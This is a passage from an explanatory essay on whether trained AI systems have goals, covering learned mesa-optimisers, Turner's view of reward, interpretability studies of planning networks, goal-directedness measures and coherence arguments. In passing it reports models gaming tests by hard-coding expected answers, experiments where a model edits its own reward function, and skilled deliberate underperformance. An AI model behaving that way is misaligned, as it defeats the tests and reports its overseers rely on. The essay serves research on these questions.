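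These devices suggest what to look for in a system that nobody designed by hand. The system should have an internal state that represents the outcome it pursues, and it should compare its options by predicting their consequences. If a researcher changes only the represented goal, the system should switch to actions that suit the new goal, including in situations it did not encounter in training. The thermostat's dial stores a kind of goal, and turning it changes what the thermostat does, but the thermostat isn't a planner because it doesn't predict the consequences of its actions. A weather model makes excellent predictions but isn't a planner either, because it has no goal.

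### Learned optimisers

Nobody writes a utility function into a neural network, but training might produce one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the standard account of how this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as possible outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal algorithm, not on how well it performs. For example, a bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the optimising.

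A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that lead to a low loss. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser and the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour under ideal conditions. A brick, for example, has only a behavioural objective, of the trivial kind that Shah constructed. This distinction is close to the one between the target and summary readings.

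The mesa-objective can differ from the objective used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives an example similar to the delivery robot and its yellow floors. An agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may end up searching for red things.

Why would training favour a network that searches? Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, since a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search pays off when situations vary a lot, and they give a simple model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can contribute x bits of search of its own. Training has to spread the rest of the budget over all N kinds, while the network can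 direct its whole search at the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

When P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², for example, the best x for two kinds of situation is 1, and nearly all of the roughly 5,000 bits come from training. With a hundred kinds, the best x is 50, and the network's own search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With two hundred or more, the whole budget should go into building the search.

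Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable assumptions. An important one is that the situations have nothing in common. In most real tasks, a habit learned in one situation helps in others, so habits take less training to learn than the formula implies. They also list pressures against search. Training that penalises slow computation favours ready-made answers. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure if a half-built one is useless. But a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter to encode than the list of turns for one long maze, so a training method that favours simple networks may favour search.

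A more serious difficulty is defining an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they have no general and precise definition, so it is hard to tell whether a given network is one. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Many networks could fall between a planner and a set of habits. A network might compare two or three options by rough estimates of their value, or pursue different ends in different contexts, without storing one overall utility function. Whether such a network "explicitly represents" an objective depends on what those words mean, which the 2019 paper leaves open.

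### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target", although reward is an obvious candidate if a trained network has a target. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, and he began with how they use reward.

For example, a robot's network might contain a single adjustable number, θ, and when the robot sees a can, it picks the can up with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, this probability is 0.5. When the robot picks up a can, an engineer gives a reward of 1, and the algorithm raises θ by the learning rate (say 0.4) times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability (here 0.5). θ becomes 0.2, and the probability of picking up the next can rises to about 0.55. The update uses the reward, but the network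 never receives it as an input and doesn't have to represent it.

Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In a robot that tidies up, those are the computations for recognising rubbish, approaching it and dropping it in the bin. If the robot later learns that pressing a certain button delivers reward, it will judge the plan of pressing it by its existing aims, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would then reach the bin. A robot clever enough to foresee this has a reason not to press the button.

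Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward in training, such as tidying up. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people don't aim to do that.

Turner's argument is more convincing for narrow training than for varied training. If a system trains on mazes, sonnets and tidying, each task strengthens its own habits, but a habit of working out what earns reward would help with all of them, as Turner himself mentioned. He has since dropped his assumption that a system would acquire other aims before it had any concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. He now considers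 reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that would reliably give up the task to get the reward.

A language model that cheats by writing the expected answers to a programmer's tests into its code may be pursuing reward, or it may simply have learned that passing tests is the task. Turner favours the second explanation. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually trained a model towards editing its own reward function, and the model did so in only a tiny share of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against a strong drive to tamper with reward, but weaker evidence against the pursuit of reward by legitimate means, because a system doing that would look like one that just does the task.

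According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer known as Gwern raised a different objection, replying to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for systems that plan. If engineers build a system that learns to predict reward and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted total, predicted reward takes the place of U in the route planner's formula. But the target is still inside the model. If the model covers only a board game, high predicted reward means winning positions, because the model doesn't include the computer memory that stores the reward.

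The essay *Two notions of a goal* agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but rejects the idea that reward is merely a cause. It distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from a success metric, which determines what target states the agent acquires. An agent that keeps learning has to weigh what it currently thinks best against trying something new that might turn out better. The essay argues that only a quantity the agent is optimising can settle such conflicts, and that this quantity is reward. That conclusion is too strong, since many algorithms explore simply by adding randomness to their actions. Turner's claim is also about what the trained policy pursues, whereas it is the training algorithm that changes the weights to increase reward. The policy and the algorithm are easy to separate in a network whose weights are frozen after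 training, but in a system that never stops learning they work together, and "the agent" could refer to either.

### What researchers have found inside networks

These arguments lead to different predictions about what is inside a trained network, and interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal activity represents, have started to test them. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some fact, such as a future move in a game, from that activity. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the better studies also edit the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

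The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. Using probes, they could tell for each square whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before its first move. They then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, when the edit concerned the player's path, and in 56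 to 81 per cent when it concerned a box's path. Random edits of similar size produced this result much less often.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Groups of activations, which they call path channels, store the planned direction of movement at each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one step at a time, using weights that encode where each move leads. Obstacles send a negative signal back along a path and erase it, and when two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the other. Wiping the memory of the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points, while wiping that of the remaining channels reduced it by 11.

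Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. Their network represents predicted consequences, and some of its channels mark the target squares, but the objective is harder to find. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, yet the activity along a path doesn't fall as the path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the ends of that path meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Reward seems to have produced a preference for short routes without a stored score for length, which fits Turner's picture better than the picture of a planner that contains the reward function.

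A chess network can evaluate positions well without choosing its moves by that evaluation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network without its search program and found that a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to the seventh move of a sequence, which seems to be near the limit, and reports signs that the network considers several branches. But Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers had the winning move and the final output was a different one. Many of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the later layers favoured safer play. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than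 after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the value head's scores would usually have chosen the correct one. So the network is part of a planner when it runs with its search program, but on its own it sometimes plays against its own evaluation.

Language models can also represent which action is better without choosing it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a small grid with hidden obstacles and on a simulated shopping site. Probes could identify the better of the available actions from the models' internal activations. On the grid, the models chose a worse move in 34 to 58 per cent of positions even though the probe had identified the best one. In less than 2 per cent, they chose the best move when the probe had not identified it. The researchers trained the probes on their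 own definition of value, so the result shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not whether the models treat it as value.

Editing the activity along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on choices. Luo and colleagues had more success when they measured how the activity naturally differs between better and worse options and added that difference. A controller that read the probe and applied this edit raised the smallest model's success rate on the grid from 14 to 30 per cent. The controller performed the last step of planning, picking the option with the highest score, which the model didn't do reliably by itself.

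In ordinary text, the goals that researchers have found are very short-term. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, looking for cases where a model represents a word it is going to write and adjusts earlier words to fit it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has internal features for that word that cause it to write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. Steering a model towards a chosen word in prose led to some planning for that word. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to editing the route planner's score, since the edits to the Sokoban networks changed the planned route but not the goal.

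## Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

Any system's behaviour fits some utility function, and researchers can rarely point to one inside a trained network. A position between the summary and target readings holds that a system has a goal to the degree that ascribing the goal to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This position requires only evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't imply that every system has a goal.

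### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one expects a thing to do what it was built to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock expects it to ring on time, and needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player can predict this way that a computer won't take her knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, even if she knows nothing about its circuits.

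Dennett holds that a thing really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many cases. He applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants the best way to ground.

One objection is that goals then depend on the observer. A visitor may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need to. Robert Nozick raised an extreme version of this objection. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered him with the case of an alien that can calculate all the physical causes involved. It could predict what people do without ascribing beliefs to anyone, but Dennett thinks it would miss something real. Suppose a woman has to catch a train and will take a taxi to the station if the bus doesn't come. The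 alien can calculate either journey, but its calculation for the bus doesn't show that she would also have reached the station by taxi.

This reply helps only where a goal captures a pattern that other descriptions miss, a condition the philosopher Jonathan Bennett set in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looking for food meets the condition, because it searches in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A thermostat fails it, because "the strip cools and the switch closes" covers the same events as an explanation by goals. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a related test, whether a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in the physical system. One can measure both how much behaviour an explanation covers and how long the program is.

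### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a probability. Their observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and takes the best action for it, except that it errs with some probability ε. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

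P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, with each explanation weighted by its initial plausibility. M_device is the same average over the device explanations.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. In ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, it goes to the cheese every time. If every ε is equally likely at first, the goal "get the cheese" gives these ten choices a probability of 1/11. The device explanation needs separate tendencies for cheese on the left and cheese on the right. If the observer knows neither in advance, it gives the same choices a probability of 1/6 · 1/6 = 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.77, and it would be 0.96 after a hundred such runs. The agent explanation gives the choices a higher probability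 because its one assumption covers both situations, which is Bennett's condition in numerical form.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the method gave a 99.9 per cent probability that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. One that switched targets halfway looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally change goals. The method has no third category, so it classed a triangle that moved at random for a hundred steps as a device with 92 per cent probability, although neither explanation predicted its movement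 well.

Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer, including the observer's prior knowledge and computing power, as their paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, suggests. They also accept that an "agent" in their sense may not plan. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can suggest strong moves without any search. The description "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description of this network, which is mostly a huge list of weights.

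### Charging for complexity

With only four balloons to choose from, the observer can't invent a goal to fit the behaviour. If every utility function is allowed, however, one of them will just list what the system did, as in Shah's construction. The general version of *Agents and Devices* deals with this by assigning an initial weight of 2^−ℓ to any explanation that takes ℓ bits to write down.

Suppose a system has made 100 choices between left and right, and 90 of them led to cheese. A utility function that lists the choices predicts them perfectly but takes about 100 bits to write down. Treating each choice as a coin toss also takes 100 bits, one per choice, so the list saves no bits. "Get the cheese" might take 10 bits to state. If we assume the system pursues this goal with a 10 per cent error rate, each expected choice takes 0.15 bits to record and each exception takes 3.3, which adds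 47 bits. The total is 57 bits, so the goal is a much better explanation than the list.

The penalty needs care because a device is any program, so it could itself contain a goal and a general planning routine. The agent explanation can therefore be shorter by at most the length of that routine. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, which counts heavily against such devices. But the planning in agent explanations isn't penalised, so everything may then look like an agent. One remedy they suggest is to double the penalty for the length of the utility function. This may work, but an observer can't determine from the system's behaviour how large the penalty should be.

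The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy instead compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. On her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by the standard of U and ζ, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

C combines the length of a program with the time and memory it uses, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a neutral starting point. A policy therefore scores high if its goal is simple to state and no simple policy pursues that goal as successfully. For chess, a hundred bytes of code might recognise checkmate, while a network that plays well might take up a billion bytes. A utility function that lists the policy's behaviour is about as complex as the policy itself, so g is near zero.

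Computing time matters here because a very short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end, given practically unlimited time. Kosoy later added a version that counts only program length, but there only a policy that no computer can run gets the highest score. Both versions measure skill together with purpose, so a clumsy system that tries hard gets a low g because some simple policy would do just as well. Kosoy also listed the difficulty of computing g as an open problem.

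### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which researchers can compute, at least for small problems. They illustrated it with a mouse like the one above.

The calculation starts with a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which variables affect which others. S is the side the cheese is on, left or right with equal probability. D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D because the mouse can see the cheese, and S and D together determine T.

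Next comes a candidate utility function. Here U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The researchers then need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. They don't want to assume that it is perfect, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, and so build in no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

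π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of going in direction d when the cheese is on side s, and the sum is over the available directions. The number β sets how closely the choice follows the utility. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, for large β it nearly always goes to the cheese, and for negative β it tends to go the other way.

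The score says how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than random choice does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)].

E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does, and n is the number of options, here 2. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, because π_β then also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

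| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score is at least zero, because random choice is one of the policies, and at most the sum of ln n over all decisions. It is zero if the system can't influence the outcome. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a simpler method, with β fixed at 1, would rate the mouse as more goal-directed towards the doubled utility function, even though both functions represent the same preferences.

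If nobody knows what the system might be pursuing, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For the variable T there are only three: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

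### Hard cases

The bottom row of the table looks odd because a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high for the goal of getting it as one that always does. *Agents and Devices* also gives the two mice equal scores in this setting, 0.77 after ten runs, since ε can be anything up to 1. MacDermott and colleagues defend their score as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is clearly responding to it. They add that one could give the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than chance, which would turn 0.69 into −0.69. That seems better for judging whether the mouse pursues cheese. On Kosoy's definition, the mouse that always misses gets no credit for that goal, because walking at random would achieve more. None of the measures distinguishes a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that likes it but confuses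 left with right.

Suppose a mouse faces four corridors and always takes the nearest, which leads to cheese. If the other three are dead ends, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39. If two of them also lead to cheese, its MEG drops to ln(4/3), or 0.29, because a mouse that just wants cheese would use all three good corridors equally. The result from the method of Orseau and colleagues differs even more between the two settings. After ten runs, the probability that the mouse is an agent with the goal of getting cheese is 0.96 in the first setting and less than 0.001 in the second. Kosoy's g is low in both, since "take the nearest corridor" is a very short program.

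MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, and between 16 and 19 when three or four did. But when the researchers did not specify the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

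A low score is correct here because when most options succeed, success is weak evidence of what the system is trying to achieve. The score doesn't show that the mouse with three good corridors cares less about cheese. Testing that would require blocking some of the corridors.

A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose an engineer records the move a planning program makes at every square of a maze and stores the moves in a table. All three measures give the table and the planner the same score, because they use only behaviour. Dennett would presumably accept this, and so should anyone who only wants to predict behaviour in that maze. On the target reading, the equal scores are wrong, as they would be for a chess program and the network that imitates it.

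If the engineer blocks a passage and tells the planner, only the planner finds a way round. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score applies only to the situations where it is measured. They suggest that goals that still predict behaviour after changes like the blocked passage may be the true ones, but leave this to later work. An earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues required an agent to adapt when the workings of its environment change, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer, which depends on which variables the researcher labels as workings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

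### The choice of variables

A MEG score is measured for a chosen set of variables, and a different set can give a completely different score. If the variables are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, for the reason Shah gave. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They avoid the problem by measuring goals about other things, such as the state of the environment, whereas *Agents and Devices* relies on a complexity penalty.

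Leaving out the right variable has the opposite effect. Suppose the mouse always goes to a warm lamp, which is on the same side as the cheese half the time. Its score is 0 for cheese and 0.69 for warmth, so a researcher who recorded only the cheese would see no sign of a goal. Similarly, a robot that fetches a red or a blue block as told, each half the time, scores 0 for the colour it brings but the full 0.69 if the variables include the instruction.

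The maximum score also depends on how finely one divides the options. It is ln 2 for a choice between left and right, but ln 360, or about 5.9, for the mouse's heading to the nearest degree. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

Even with well-chosen variables, a high score may not show what the system ultimately wants. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only through its final position, its score for that position is at least as high as its score for the cheese. This is useful in practice because an agent with a goal for next week will already show goal-directed behaviour towards outcomes tomorrow.

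### Success without a goal

Success at a task is weak evidence of a goal, because it can have other causes. If there is cheese at both ends of the corridor, the mouse always succeeds, but its MEG is 0. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse with a stiff neck that can only turn left also succeeds every time, and its MEG is 0.69. This score is wrong because MEG compares the goal with random choice, and a stiff neck isn't random. The comparison between agents and devices does better here. With only one situation to explain, ten left turns have a probability of 1/11 under both explanations, so the chance that the mouse is an agent stays at one half. Moving the cheese to the right would show whether the mouse follows the cheese or only turns left.

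The kind of mistakes a system makes also affects its score. In another CliffWorld experiment, policies mostly took the best action but sometimes moved at random. When only 10 per cent of moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 with an open utility function. The score for the real reward was probably low because the noisy maximisers in MEG rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas a policy that slips at random is as likely to slip at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The low score may therefore reflect the model of error more than the policy's aim.

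An agent can also use its skill to avoid an outcome. A chess champion who lets her young daughter win loses every game, and needs some skill to do it convincingly. Her signed score for winning is negative, although she could win whenever she liked. Her games don't show how strong a player she is. Researchers who score language models likewise have to find out separately what a model can do.

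## Why inconsistent preferences are costly, and what that proves

An agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades, each of which looks good to it, and end up worse off than if it had refused them all. The coherence argument uses this fact to predict how very capable AI systems will behave:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility is open to sure losses.
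2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents act as if they maximised expected utility.

An agent suffers a sure loss if it ends up with less of something it values, and no more of anything else, than it would have had by acting differently. Decision theorists call this following a dominated strategy.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought the argument into AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions (Omohundro, 2008), which is a claim on the target reading. In a talk on the paper (Self-Aware Systems, *The Basic AI Drives*, 2009), he claimed only that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit it. The argument supports at most this weaker claim, because an agent's losses depend on what it does,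 not on how it decides.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he spends $900,000 on a treatment that saves one patient and turns down another that would save one patient per $300,000, moving the money would save three people instead of one. If no reallocation would save more lives, Robert's decisions fit some fixed price per life, at least when each treatment is small compared with his budget. More than one price may fit. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, a price of $510,000 fits his decisions as well as one of $590,000. Robert may never have thought of a price, perhaps because the idea appals him.

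### How to lose sixty dollars

The simplest inconsistency is a circle of preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a case set in 1955. A dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 a year. He could also make her an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the difference in prestige. The dean knows this and charges her $20 for every change of contract.

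| She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| full professor | assistant professor | $20 |
| assistant professor | associate professor | $40 |
| associate professor | full professor | $60 |

She is back with her first contract, $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

This works only if her preferences stay the same and the contract she gets back is the same thing to her as the one she gave up. Ngo's traveller, by contrast, may have wanted the round trip. The academic must also care enough about each change to pay for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a tiny amount to get it, so the dean could charge her just a penny if she were reluctant.

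She must also fail to look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. If she held the associate contract, she would pay to become a full professor again. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her a full professor and $60 poorer, and she would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her old one, so she is no worse off.

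Foresight doesn't protect her from every scheme, though. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the dean first asks for $20 to leave her contract alone and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for nothing, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship for nothing. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer, she would choose assistant over full. At the offer before it, she would in effect be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would choose associate. So she is now choosing between staying a full professor for $20 and becoming an associate professor. She prefers to stay, so she pays $20 to keep the contract she already has. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can make her pay more than a million dollars.

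Even here, the academic has to judge each choice only by what can still happen. If she could decide at the outset to refuse everything and stick to that decision, she would keep both the contract and the money. Gustafsson thinks such resolve is not a rational way to avoid the loss.

His argument also has a different purpose from the coherence argument. He wants to show that circular preferences are irrational, and one possible scheme is enough to show this, even if people are unlikely to meet such a dean. Anyone making a prediction about AI systems has to consider how often such schemes occur and how much effort it takes to guard against them.

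### What the theorems cover

An agent without circular preferences can still break the other axioms. Yudkowsky describes a money pump for people who violate independence in the way Allais identified. Such a person might prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that decides whether she plays at all.

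Yudkowsky shows her a switch set to the certain million. In a minute he will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets whichever option the switch is set to. She pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back. She has lost one penny on heads or two on tails, and would have lost nothing by leaving the switch alone. As with the dean's first scheme, she could avoid the loss by looking ahead, since there is no point in paying for a change that she knows she will reverse.

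Yudkowsky says in a footnote that none of his demonstrations is really a theorem. He presents them as glimpses of a large family of proven results. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that people usually cite and found that none of them proves that an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
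|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | They don't concern losses |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
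| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Yudkowsky gives a simple example of a Dutch book. Someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. He offers her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. By her figures the offer is worth 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts, and she loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. The example shows that she needs to correct her beliefs, but it doesn't limit what she may prefer.

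The complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, and Yudkowsky considers it the real argument for expected utility. The theorem does concern dominated strategies, but its proof assumes that each outcome already has a number for how good it is, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no such numbers.

Some critics thought Thornley was quibbling about a name, because these theorems obviously have something to do with coherence. He replied that people may call them what they like, but that the argument's opening premise still has no proof. There have been later attempts to prove it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes a world without chance events and an agent that cares only about the world's final state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that care about how things come about, such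 as the musician who wants to play the whole song.

Money pumps are arguments whose assumptions one can dispute. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent's preferences are incomplete if there is a gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley tells gaps from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

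The owner prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but she can't compare either with the album. Her preferences aren't circular, so the dean's schemes don't work on her. But no utility function represents her preferences. Under a utility function, two options have equal utility if she prefers neither to the other, so the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though the egg with a dollar must have higher utility than the egg alone.

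Trades can still cost her money. She starts with A-plus, and a dealer offers her B, the album, for it. She doesn't prefer A-plus to B, so she may accept. He then offers her A, the egg without the dollar, for the album, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she has lost a dollar for nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

Unlike the academic, the egg's owner has no preference that pushes her into either of these trades. Thornley therefore proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, after turning down A-plus, she refuses A and keeps the album. She loses nothing by her own standards by refusing, because she didn't prefer A to the album.

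Thornley proves that the rule never forces her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. If she had turned down X and now had to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y, the rule would forbid Y, and Z would be even worse. But she would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept X.

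Without advance knowledge, she can get stuck. If the dealer took back the album after the first trade and left her to choose between the plain egg and a cracked one, the rule would forbid both. Thornley would blame that loss on her ignorance, not her preferences. She needs less foresight if she can always keep what she has. What she holds is then never worse than anything she has turned down, and neither is any offer she prefers to it. She can therefore accept every offer she prefers to what she has and refuse the rest.

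### Objections to the rule

The rule makes her choices depend on the past. Suppose two people have the same preferences, both hold the album, and both are offered the plain egg, but only one of them once owned A-plus. She has to refuse the egg, and the other person doesn't. In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson argued that she has no reason to rule out the egg, since nothing better than it is still available. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent can also avoid them by completing its preferences.

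That may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction, and an engineer can certainly build a machine that remembers what it has turned down. If an agent can avoid sure losses either by following a rule or by filling the gaps in its preferences, we can't tell which it does just from seeing that it avoids them. The rule's practical drawback is that the agent needs a record of every option it has refused, whereas an agent with a utility function only has to look at its current options.

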